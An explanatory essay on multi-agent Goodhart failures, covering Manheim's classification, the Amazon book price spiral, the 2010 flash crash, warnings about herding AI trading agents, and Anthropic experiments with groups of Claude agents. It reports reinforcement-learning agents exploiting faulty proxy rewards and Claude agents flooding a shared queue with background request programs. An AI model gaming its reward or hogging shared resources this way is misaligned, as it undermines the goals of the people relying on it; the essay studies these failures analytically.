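# Goodhart failures among several interacting agents, and whether deployed systems already show them

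## Goodhart's law, several agents and a disputed claim

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking the thing it stood for once someone uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, put it forward in 1975 in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. In the wording economists usually quote, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern wrote the shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's history reposted on a central-banking blog.

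Goodhart's law began as a joke based on a real episode. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, called it a "jocular footnote" and found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on it. A few years before the conference, the Bank of England had asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much people and firms would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, both for a narrow definition of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the result as one argument for scrapping direct limits on bank lending in 1971, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money.

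Within a couple of years the broad-money relationship had broken down. Lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributed much of this to the banks, which, once free of the limits, competed for market share by offering ever better rates on deposits. Eventually some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back. The M1 relationship remained stable. He found the same pattern abroad. Money equations broke down in most developed countries in 1972–74, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

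Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stressed that the regularities that collapse in this way can be statistically sound and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If the rules for banks change, the old data describe a system that no longer exists.

The episode behind Goodhart's law involved a whole banking system, with each bank pursuing its own target, though people usually describe it with one controller and one measure. Researchers have only more recently asked what happens to a measure when several parties optimise at once, and whether systems in use already fail because of it. In 2018 and 2019, the researcher David Manheim drew up the classification that most directly addresses these questions, and during that time he changed his mind, or at least his wording, about the answer.

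### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A party's goal is what it wants from a system, and its proxy, or metric, is the measurable quantity it optimises instead. An agent is anything that chooses actions to raise a metric, whether a person, a firm, a pricing program or an AI model with access to tools. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy because of optimisation.

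In their basic set-up, a "regulator" (whoever does the choosing) wants to pick states of the world in which the goal *G* is high. It can observe only a metric *M*, not *G* itself, so it accepts every state in which *M* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* means selecting harder. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier proposed four mechanisms by which this goes wrong, and he illustrated each with height and basketball in MIRI's *New paper*.

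The regressional variant requires only noise. Let *M* = *G* + noise. A state with a very high *M* probably has both a high *G* and positive noise, so its *G* tends to fall short of *M*. If goal and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread, the best guess of *G* for a state that scores 4 is 2, because on average half of any high score is noise. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably lose to a much shorter professional. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest, since in the simple case a higher score still means a better expected outcome, which leaves the regulator disappointed but no worse off.

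In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The regulator may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary data, such as a straight line to a curve that is nearly straight over the observed range. Or the relationship may change at a boundary, with *G* = *M* + *x* for values of *M* up to *a* and *G* = *M* + *y* beyond it. Even a perfect model of everything observed so far would not predict that change.

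Both of these arise from selection alone, whereas the causal variant arises when the regulator intervenes. Basketball skill correlates with height, but taking up basketball will not make a short person taller. An intervention can break the link between metric and goal by acting on a cause they share, on a step between them, or on the metric itself, as when a teacher simply alters the grades. This can happen even if the regulator was right about the correlation beforehand. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner places windmills according to accurate measurements of wind speed, but builds so many in one area that they alter the wind and the measurements no longer hold.

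The adversarial variant involves an agent with a different goal. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an agent that exploits the regulator's metric unprompted from one whose incentive the regulator created. They call the second case the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

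The adversarial variant requires two parties, so it is an odd fourth member of a list about single regulators. Manheim evidently agreed. When he restated the single-agent failures as a starting point for his own paper, he left the adversarial variant out and kept the total at four by splitting the extremal variant in two. He developed the adversarial variant into a separate classification.

### When other agents break the proxy

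In the windmill example, ten developers might each put up a few windmills. No single developer's windmills slow the wind enough to matter, and each developer is right to trust the measurements for its own windmills. Together, the windmills may still spoil the site for everyone. No developer has an opponent, and none has made an error that it could find by checking its own plans.

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defined such cases as multi-agent optimisation failures, in which an agent that can achieve good outcomes in some scenarios instead behaves in ways that harm its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. This can happen because the agent's objective no longer matches its goal, or because the relationship it had learned between its actions, its metric and its goal has changed.

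The definition covers both malicious and innocent behaviour, and it applies even when one participant fails while the system as a whole carries on working. It includes any kind of agent, however it learns or optimises, provided that it can act on the world. Manheim assumes only that the agents are not completely sealed off or restricted to answering questions. But the agent that fails must harm itself. Two sellers' pricing programs that settle on high prices at the buyers' expense therefore fit the definition poorly, because they have not obviously harmed their own outcomes. This is one of several objections to the scheme.

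Manheim argues that every model simplifies, so a controller can't perfectly control a system more complex than its model of it. Other agents are a special source of trouble because they respond, which makes a system much more complex. He uses Texas Hold'em poker to show how fast this complexity grows. With two players and no betting, there are about 2.8 trillion possible situations, and a third player multiplies that by roughly a thousand. Betting adds even more complexity. Each bet reveals something about the bettor's cards but may also be meant to mislead, so players have to revise their estimates of the other hands after every bet. Each player therefore needs a model of the others, who in turn need a model of that player. Real agents simplify by treating the others as noise or assuming that nobody is working against them, which works until the others behave in a way the simplification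 left out.

That argument establishes that the preconditions for failure are present wherever complex agents interact without coordinating, but not how often failures occur or whether the resulting errors are large or trivial. A shopkeeper's model of her competitors is also wrong, for example, but she usually stays in business despite the errors.

Manheim sorted the failures into five classes:

- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state where a metric fails, though at least one of them did not anticipate it.
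- Coordination failure: agents whose goals are potentially compatible clash anyway.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent uses its knowledge of a victim's metric to pick the situations in which the victim chooses badly, or chooses what suits the opponent.
- Input spoofing and filtering: someone feeds an agent false evidence, or hides true evidence from it.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses that control to change the victim's objective, data or output.

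The first two failures need no ill will. The last three involve an opponent and a victim, and are ordered roughly by how deeply the opponent interferes, first with the victim's situation, then with its evidence, and finally with its machinery.

### "Not yet observed" and "already occurring"

The scheme started as a forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, in which Manheim asked for feedback and remarked that most of his examples came from human affairs. A preprint followed in October 2018, *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems* (Manheim, 2018). In the online abstract of its first version, he wrote that multi-agent failures were less well understood than single-agent ones at least partly because they were "not yet observed in practice". The PDF of that version doesn't contain the phrase.

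The revised paper reached the journal at the end of February 2019 and appeared on 5 April. By then Manheim was describing the failures as "already occurring, largely unnoticed". The first preprint had appeared less than six months before publication, and the world probably did not change that much in between. Several of his cases were also old. He cites Enron, which collapsed in 2001. It owned equipment in an electricity market that set prices by a known optimisation procedure, and it could legally time maintenance to move those prices. He also cites two simple pricing bots on Amazon that drove the price of a biology book into the tens of millions of dollars, and trading strategies known as "momentum ignition", in which a trader sets off a price move to exploit the traders who follow it.

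So the description changed. In a reply beneath the forum post, Manheim pointed readers to the preprint for "a few examples of these failure modes that occur in practice", and added that the ones from finance were mostly ways to create momentum ignition. He was therefore attributing real examples to the same preprint whose listed abstract denied that there were any. On a charitable reading, the two wordings are close, because a failure that everyone overlooks is, in a sense, one that nobody has observed. But an empirical claim that something is happening unnoticed should come with a way to detect it.

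Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as an agent. If a pricing bot that multiplies a rival's price by a constant is an agent, interacting agents had failed in public well before 2018. The paper's evidence is much weaker if the claim is about learning systems that model each other, and most of its real-world cases involve people and firms with fairly ordinary tools.

The published claim is also more modest than the abstract alone suggests. In the discussion section, Manheim calls the failures seen so far "minimally disruptive". He explains that many of the failures he describes become more serious as agents become more sophisticated, and that the agents then in use were rudimentary. He expected the problem to get worse as developers deployed more systems and more complex ones. He is therefore claiming that these failures already happen, that they do little damage so far, and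 that they will grow. Evidence for one of these claims does very little to support the others. For example, a single well-documented case would show that the failures happen, but it wouldn't make the forecast any more likely.

### Five questions to put to a case

Whether a particular case supports "already occurring" depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Was the system in real use?
2. Were at least two agents optimising something?
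3. Whose proxy failed, and whose goal did it stand for?
4. Did proxy and goal measurably part?
5. Would one agent alone have produced the failure?

Real use means that people relied on the system for some purpose other than finding out how it fails. The requirement of two optimisers excludes cases in which one program misbehaves and harms any number of bystanders who are not choosing actions to raise a metric of their own.

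When several agents interact, it matters whose proxy failed. In Manheim's toy models every agent *i* has its own metric *M*<sub>*i*</sub> and its own goal *G*<sub>*i*</sub>, although he notes that he often leaves the goal unspecified to keep the model general. In a real case, an unspecified goal lets any bad outcome, such as rising prices, a degraded service or a ranking full of junk, pass for a Goodhart effect, since someone always wanted otherwise. The same event may also be a failure of one party's proxy and a success of another's, as when a trader profits by tricking a rival's program.

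It is hard to show that a proxy has diverged from its goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a regulator uses a metric because it cannot observe the goal. Whoever investigates the failure afterwards usually cannot observe the goal either, so they rely on a second proxy with its own flaws. Divergence is easiest to establish where the goal has a natural measure that nobody was optimising at the time, such as the price at which a good normally sells.

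The question most often left unanswered is whether a single agent would have produced the failure alone. It comes from Manheim's remark on accidental steering, which he separates from the ordinary case because "the failing agent alone does not (or cannot) trigger the failure". An agent that cannot trigger the failure alone needs the others, but one that merely did not might have done so later or with more effort, in which case the others only hastened it. Telling these cases apart requires a single-agent baseline, which is the result when one agent does the same task alone. Without a baseline, we can't rule out that each agent in a group that games its metric is doing what it would have done alone.

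The British money episode is a good case for testing these questions because at first it seems to pass them all. The system was a national economy, so it was in real use. The banks were optimising, each for its own market share. The proxy, £M3, was the Bank of England's, and the aim behind it was to control the growth of nominal incomes and, through them, inflation.

The British case is an awkward example of divergence between a measure and what it is meant to track. The estimated equation failed in 1972–73, but Goodhart concedes that £M3 surged before inflation did and slowed before inflation fell, which left nearly all British monetarists more convinced than ever that broad money was the thing to watch. A clearer divergence came in 1980, when £M3 was the official centrepiece of monetary policy. That summer the authorities lifted a control on the growth of bank deposits. Goodhart and his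 colleagues predicted that £M3 would rise by somewhat over 2% that month, but it rose by nearly 5% and kept growing fast in the following years, without a similar surge in nominal incomes. However, the jump followed from the authorities' own decision to remove a control that had been diverting business into other channels, so it resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law more than one that requires many optimisers.

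Goodhart's explanation for 1972–73 depends on competition between banks, because a bank without rivals has little reason to bid up what it pays depositors. The argument is good, but nobody could rerun the decade with one bank, and his critics had an explanation that didn't require competition, which was that monetary policy was too loose. The founding example of Goodhart's law is therefore a plausible but undemonstrated multi-agent failure.

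### Simulations, laboratory tests and products in use

The settings that make some of these questions easy to answer also make others hopeless, so it matters a great deal where a piece of evidence comes from.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four simulated environments with faulty proxy rewards and trained agents in them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. They varied how capable the agents were in four ways: the size of the model, how finely it could act, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often collected more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward than weaker ones. Because the researchers knew both rewards, they could measure the gap directly, which is rarely possible in a functioning market. In a simulation with several agents, researchers can also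 remove all but one and run it again.

The researcher who has that control also chose the situation. Pan and colleagues supplied faulty rewards in order to study them. Such a simulation establishes that a mechanism works and under what conditions, and it may show whether the effect grows or shrinks as agents improve. It cannot establish that the same thing has happened outside the simulation. These agents also exploited their rewards with no other agent to help or provoke them. Because a capable optimiser with a bad metric should be expected to fail this way on its own, a claim that interaction caused a proxy failure needs evidence that a single agent would not have produced it.

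A laboratory test puts an actual product, or the model inside one, into a situation that researchers have staged. This is stronger evidence about the system, since the behaviour belongs to something that people use or soon will. Researchers can still compare one agent with several on the same task. But the setting is still artificial. The other parties may be copies of the same model, no customer loses money, and the researchers may have searched for a scenario that would produce the failure. A developer's evaluation of its own model before release is also a laboratory test, at least as long as the agents' actions stay inside the test. If those actions reach systems that other people rely on, part of the case is no longer a laboratory test, even if nobody intended that.

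Only evidence from deployed systems can directly support the claim that these failures are "already occurring", but deployed systems make poor experiments. Nobody ran a control, the logs are partial or belong to a company with reasons to keep them private, and several things changed in the same month. The people who chose the metric may never have written down the goal it was meant to serve. Collecting more incidents does not solve this, because a hundred incidents without a baseline leave the single-agent question as open as one does.

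Sometimes the mechanism is simple enough that a calculation can replace the missing experiment. If two programs set prices by fixed formulas and someone has recovered both formulas, they can hold one price fixed and calculate where the other settles. This shows what the second program would have done on its own.

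## Safe actions that add up to a failure

Accidental steering occurs when several agents jointly push a system into a state where a metric fails. It can happen without an opponent or any conflict between the agents. Manheim explains it with two toy models small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows what an investigator would have to find in a real case.

### Ten agents and a threshold

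In the threshold model, each agent *i* controls one variable, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and its metric is the size of that variable. The agents share a goal, which equals a constant *a* plus the total of all the *x*'s when that total is at or below a threshold *T*. Above *T*, the goal equals *a* minus the total. Each agent therefore helps everyone by raising its own *x* until the total exceeds *T*.

With ten agents and *T* = 100, if each agent is at 9, the total is 90 and the goal is *a* + 90. If each is at 11, the total is 110 and the goal is *a* − 110. But if one agent moves from 9 to 11 while the others stay at 9, the total rises only to 92 and the goal improves. An agent that tested this move would correctly conclude that it was safe and useful.

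| Agents that have moved from 9 to 11 | Total | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | *a* + 90 |
| 1 | 92 | *a* + 92 |
| 5 | 100 | *a* + 100 |
| 6 | 102 | *a* − 102 |
| 10 | 110 | *a* − 110 |

Each of the first five agents to move raises the goal by 2. The sixth makes the same move and lowers it by 202 for everyone, although its own metric rises from 9 to 11, just as theirs did.

Manheim attributes the difficulty to what the agents can't see. They are collaborating, but none of them can observe the others' variables, so they have no obvious way to keep the total below *T*. If they knew the threshold and how many of them there were, they could settle on 10 each. In practice, he notes, people often fail to identify such a limit until something breaks. Of these two kinds of ignorance, only the inability to see the others' variables requires several agents. A single agent in charge of all ten variables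 could see the total, but it would still go past 100 if it didn't know the threshold.

The threshold model also puts no limit on how far one agent can go. With the other nine at 9, an agent that raised its *x* to 20 would cross the line by itself. Manheim's other model, group over-optimisation, rules this out. In that model the agents push on a metric that tracks the goal up to a turning point and runs against it afterwards. No agent can move the metric as far as the turning point alone, but together they can move it past that point. Suppose the turning point is 10 and each of three agents can add 4. Two agents bring the metric to 8, and the goal rises with it. The third brings the metric to 12, where the goal is 10 − 12 = −2.

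Manheim's everyday example is fishing across several regions. Each group can see its local fish, but the whole population collapses once the combined catch passes some level, and it recovers very slowly. The formula leaves out this slow recovery, so agents in the threshold model could undo the damage at once by going back to 9.

### The $23 million book

Manheim's automated example is *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology sold on Amazon. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley wanted an extra copy. Used copies started at $35.54. One of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, cost $2,198,177.95. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, described how he kept reloading the page until he worked out the pricing rules.

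Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.2684).

These ratios reproduce the prices Eisen saw. Starting from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95, one round gives about $2.79 million and two give about $3.54 million, both of which he recorded on the second day. Ten rounds give $23.7 million, which matches the book's peak price on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with a drop to $134.97.

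Assuming bordeebook's copy started at an ordinary price of $134.97, it took about 51 rounds to reach its peak price. About 41 of those rounds came before anyone in Eisen's laboratory looked at the page. At one round a day, the spiral would have lasted about seven weeks. Starting at $35.54 would add only five or six rounds. These counts assume that the sellers used the same rules before Eisen began watching.

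The two formulas also give the single-agent baseline, in which neither program escalates against a fixed price. If bordeebook's price stays at $134.97, profnath moves once, to $134.74, and stays there. If profnath's price stays at $106.23, bordeebook moves to $134.97 and stays there. Prices spiral only if both programs react to each other and the product of their two ratios is greater than 1. Given profnath's ratio, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have started the spiral, and the 27% markup only made it faster.

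This case fits the threshold model only loosely, because no particular price was the breaking point. The threshold was instead a value of 1 for the product of the two sellers' multipliers. Prices rose because the product was above 1, and would have fallen if it had been below 1. Each seller had chosen only one of the multipliers.

The book is an unusually clear case for judging whether interaction was necessary. The sellers were real businesses, with over 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year, but their goals are less certain. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. His preferred explanation for bordeebook was that it had no copy and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer, so it needed a price well above profnath's to cover buying one elsewhere. If he was right, both sellers achieved their proxy goals throughout,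 since profnath stayed cheapest and bordeebook kept its margin, but neither had any realistic prospect of selling a copy.

The case is weakest on optimisation, because neither program checked whether anything sold. The programs count as agents only on a broad definition that takes in the goals of their sellers, who presumably chose the constants to make money. The damage was also tiny, since the two sellers lost only a few weeks in which one of them might have sold a book for about $100.

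### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A much more expensive candidate occurred the year before, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the event to the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000.

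At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume served as a proxy for liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb a sale without a large move in price, on the reasoning that a busy market can take more.

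The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis early on and sold the matching shares or funds, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. As other buyers grew scarce, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

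Each of those trades counted as volume. At 9% of volume, the program could sell about 2,400 more contracts after 27,000 had traded, although the traders who produced that volume had absorbed only 200. The regulators' account called this a "hot potato" effect.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

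The loop between volume and selling is a sound mechanism, but how much of the crash it explains depends on how quickly contracts actually circulated. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. That adds five contracts to volume, which lets the program sell another 0.45 of a contract. Those sales allow further sales, but each round is smaller than the last, and the loop adds a little over 80% to the original selling. The selling sustains itself only if each contract changes hands at least twelve times, because only then does 9% of the added volume exceed one contract.

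Euromoney's *Securities trading*, published after the regulators' findings, reported that market participants were sceptical that the hot potato explained the crash, and suggested that it might be a red herring. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), writing as a CFTC commissioner, accepted the findings but concluded that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe and to sellers who were already struggling to find buyers before the large sale began.

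The most detailed later evidence comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, which examined E-mini transactions account by account for 6 May and the three days before. The paper isn't entirely independent of the official explanation, since the regulators had drawn on an early version of it. It found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the previous days, whereas slower market makers behaved differently. The research slides, also titled *The Flash Crash*, state flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

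This finding counts against the idea that the fast traders panicked, but it doesn't rule out accidental steering, which doesn't require anyone to behave unusually. A trading habit can be harmless from Monday to Wednesday and still contribute to a feedback loop on Thursday, when a very large program ties its sales to trading volume.

Another number in the paper is stronger evidence against the hot-potato account. Over the four days, the combined net position of all the intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to economic models in which a sudden rush of orders exceeds what market makers can absorb, so prices must fall sharply to attract other buyers. In these models, one large enough seller can cause a crash without any feedback from volume.

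Researchers also disagree about the selling program itself. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market-data firm Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the seller's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. They argued that the usual link between E-mini prices and those of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara detected abnormal order flow hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile.

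Four of the five questions about the flash crash have fairly firm answers. The market was real, and both the fund's program and the fast traders pursued measurable targets. The proxy that failed was the fund's use of trading volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb. The divergence is well documented, because regulators could compare volume with the buy orders waiting. The fifth question, whether the failure required interaction between agents, is still disputed. The fast traders very probably made the selling worse by passing contracts among themselves, but the same sale might have crashed a thin market anyway. Some of the pressure may also have come from spoofing, in which a trader posts orders intending to cancel them.

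Regulators responded mainly with circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large price move. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. A joint advisory committee issued further recommendations in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2012 the SEC approved replacing the single-share pauses with price bands and lowering the first trigger for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall.

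In the threshold model, a circuit breaker monitors the total. It doesn't have to identify an agent at fault, which is useful when there isn't one. But someone has to choose the trigger in advance, and the breaker doesn't correct the proxy that each program follows. The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause suggests that interrupting a feedback loop can work, because little about the companies in the index could have changed in that time. But a pause also gives new buyers time to arrive, so the recovery fits the simpler explanation of one overwhelming sale nearly as well.

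### Trading systems that react alike

Central banks now worry about many AI trading systems drawing the same conclusion at the same moment. The ten agents in the threshold model show why this could matter. If each agent has a 30% chance of moving from 9 to 11 on a given day, and they decide independently, six or more of them move on about 5% of days. If they all react identically to the same signal, they move together and cross the threshold on 30% of days. Each agent is still no more likely to move than before, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would find no difference.

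Similarity can also make failures less common. If each agent has an 80% chance of moving on a given day, independent agents cross the threshold on about 97% of days and identical ones on 80%. Similarity makes failures more common when they would otherwise be rare, as they usually are in a working market.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. Its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* similarly noted that risks can arise from the collective behaviour of firms even where supervisors manage the risks to each firm well.

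The committee concluded in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that present systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to parliament that month, added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in Portugal that investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Her main warning, reported in The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, was that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift from the original ones.

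The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents and hazards, therefore treats the harm as something that could plausibly happen. Later warnings were also conditional. In July the International Monetary Fund described how firms with similar systems might buy or sell at the same time, as Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock* reported. In November the US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

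Two more warnings came from London that month. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, saw such agents as a threat to the supply of liquidity. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) covered the committee's assessment, which considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. None of these warnings is based on a market event that AI agents are known to have caused.

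Much of the research is also about scenarios. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes simulations of herding that could deepen a selloff. The Bank cited these simulations when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a wait-and-see approach. It is also studying herding with the Bank for International Settlements and the German central bank, and considering market-wide "kill switches" for faulty AI models. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this advisory group cautioned against forecasting specific outcomes and preferred war games. Outside finance, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs a scenario in which trading agents in an electricity grid herd and make prices volatile.

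In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw from a simulated mutual fund. Some investors used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and others were large language models. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when economic fundamentals were strong and they had no reason to. The language models never withdrew when fundamentals were strong, but when fundamentals were intermediate, they struggled to coordinate and behaved unpredictably.

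The investors that acted in unison were the simple learners, whereas most recent warnings concern newer AI agents. Anand and colleagues attribute the runs to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after one bad experience and never discovers that it is usually fine. A lone learner can do the same, so the result alone doesn't establish how much the investors' influence on one another contributed to the runs. The result also comes from a stylised game, and different prompts or language models might produce more uniform behaviour.

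Correlated trading by AI agents therefore fails the first of the five questions, since nobody has identified a case in real use. This is limited reassurance, because Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets, and the selling program of May 2010 needed no machine learning. A small episode of herding could also look like an ordinary market decline. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need records of every account's trades, as Kirilenko and colleagues had for the E-mini, and would need to know which model was behind each account.

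## Agents that clash over shared resources

In a coordination failure, Manheim's second class, agents get in each other's way even though their goals could be compatible. They waste resources on the clash that they could have used for something they all wanted. In accidental steering, by contrast, the agents don't interfere with each other, and the harm comes from the combined effect of their actions.

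### Paying for a share

In Manheim's model of contention, several agents divide a fixed resource. Each bids part of its limited funds, receives a share in proportion to its bid, and spends the rest of its funds on using that share. The agents' goal is to maximize their combined benefit from using the resource.

Suppose two agents hold 10 each and bid for a resource that is split according to the ratio of their bids. If both bid 1, each gets half of the resource, and they have 18 left between them to spend on using it. If both bid 8, each still gets half, but they have only 4 left between them, so the extra 14 is wasted. A single agent with all 20 and no rival would have no reason to bid more than a token amount.

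Two agents that knew they shared a goal would both bid low. Manheim attributes higher bids to a conflict over intermediate aims that neither agent anticipates, but agents that each optimized a proxy would also bid higher. Suppose each agent starts with funds of 10, and its metric is its own output, which equals its share of the resource multiplied by its remaining funds. When both bid 1, each produces 4.5. If one raises its bid to 2, it gets two thirds of the resource and has 8 left, so its metric improves to about 5.3, but the other's output falls to 3 and total output drops from 9 to about 8.3. If both keep adjusting their bids to raise their own output, they settle at bids of about 3.3 and a total output of about 6.7. Neither can then gain by lowering its bid alone, so the waste can persist even though both would be better off bidding 1.

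The damage is greater if each agent uses a cruder metric and tries only to maximise its share of the resource. Neither then has a reason to stop before it has bid all 10, so each ends up with half the resource and nothing left to use it with.

Manheim's everyday example is research funding. Even if work in every field benefits everyone, researchers who prefer different projects compete for the same pool of money, and applying for it takes effort away from research. He thinks this is sometimes enough to cause a net loss. Differences in ability can do further harm when a less capable agent wins resources from a more capable one and uses them badly, which sets back a goal they share.

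### A flooded queue and abandoned code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has put groups of AI agents into several situations of this kind. Its in-house Frontier Red Team published the results on 13 August 2026 in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. All the agents were Claude models, and the researchers designed the situations, so this is laboratory evidence from one developer about its own products. Anthropic expects agents in wider use to behave less uniformly, since they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude models. In other experiments in the study, agents set prices, weighed reports from an unreliable informant and made decisions as a group.

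In the experiment closest to Manheim's model, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that submitted job requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

The requests worked like bids. An agent that asks more often than its rivals may get access first, but if they all do it, nobody gains an advantage. If each request uses up some bandwidth, the outcome may even be worse than in Manheim's model, because the bidding shrinks the resource, whereas in the model the resource stays the same size however high the bids go.

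The figure of 117 is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent their requests in an orderly way. The ratio of more than 20,000 requests to each accepted job also doesn't prove that rivalry was to blame. A single program sending 30 requests a second would produce the same ratio if the system accepted a job about every eleven minutes. The experiment lacks a single-agent baseline, which would have been easy to run.

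Anthropic attributes the flood to similarity, since agents built on the same model tend to make the same decision in the same situation. But according to an abstract posted by Science to Startup, researchers studied AI agents competing for limited resources, such as charging slots and relay bandwidth, and found that a greater variety of models made dangerous overload more likely when resources were scarce. Both findings can be true, since in the threshold model, too, identical agents caused fewer failures than independent ones when failures were already common. Together, though, they give no general reason to expect a mixture of models to keep a queue clear.

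Large groups don't always clash. Anthropic also gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. Separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods seemed to use about the same number of tokens per flaw. In this task, an agent that missed a flaw did not disrupt the other agents' work.

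Building software together is harder because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. The proportion merged fell as the groups grew, steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

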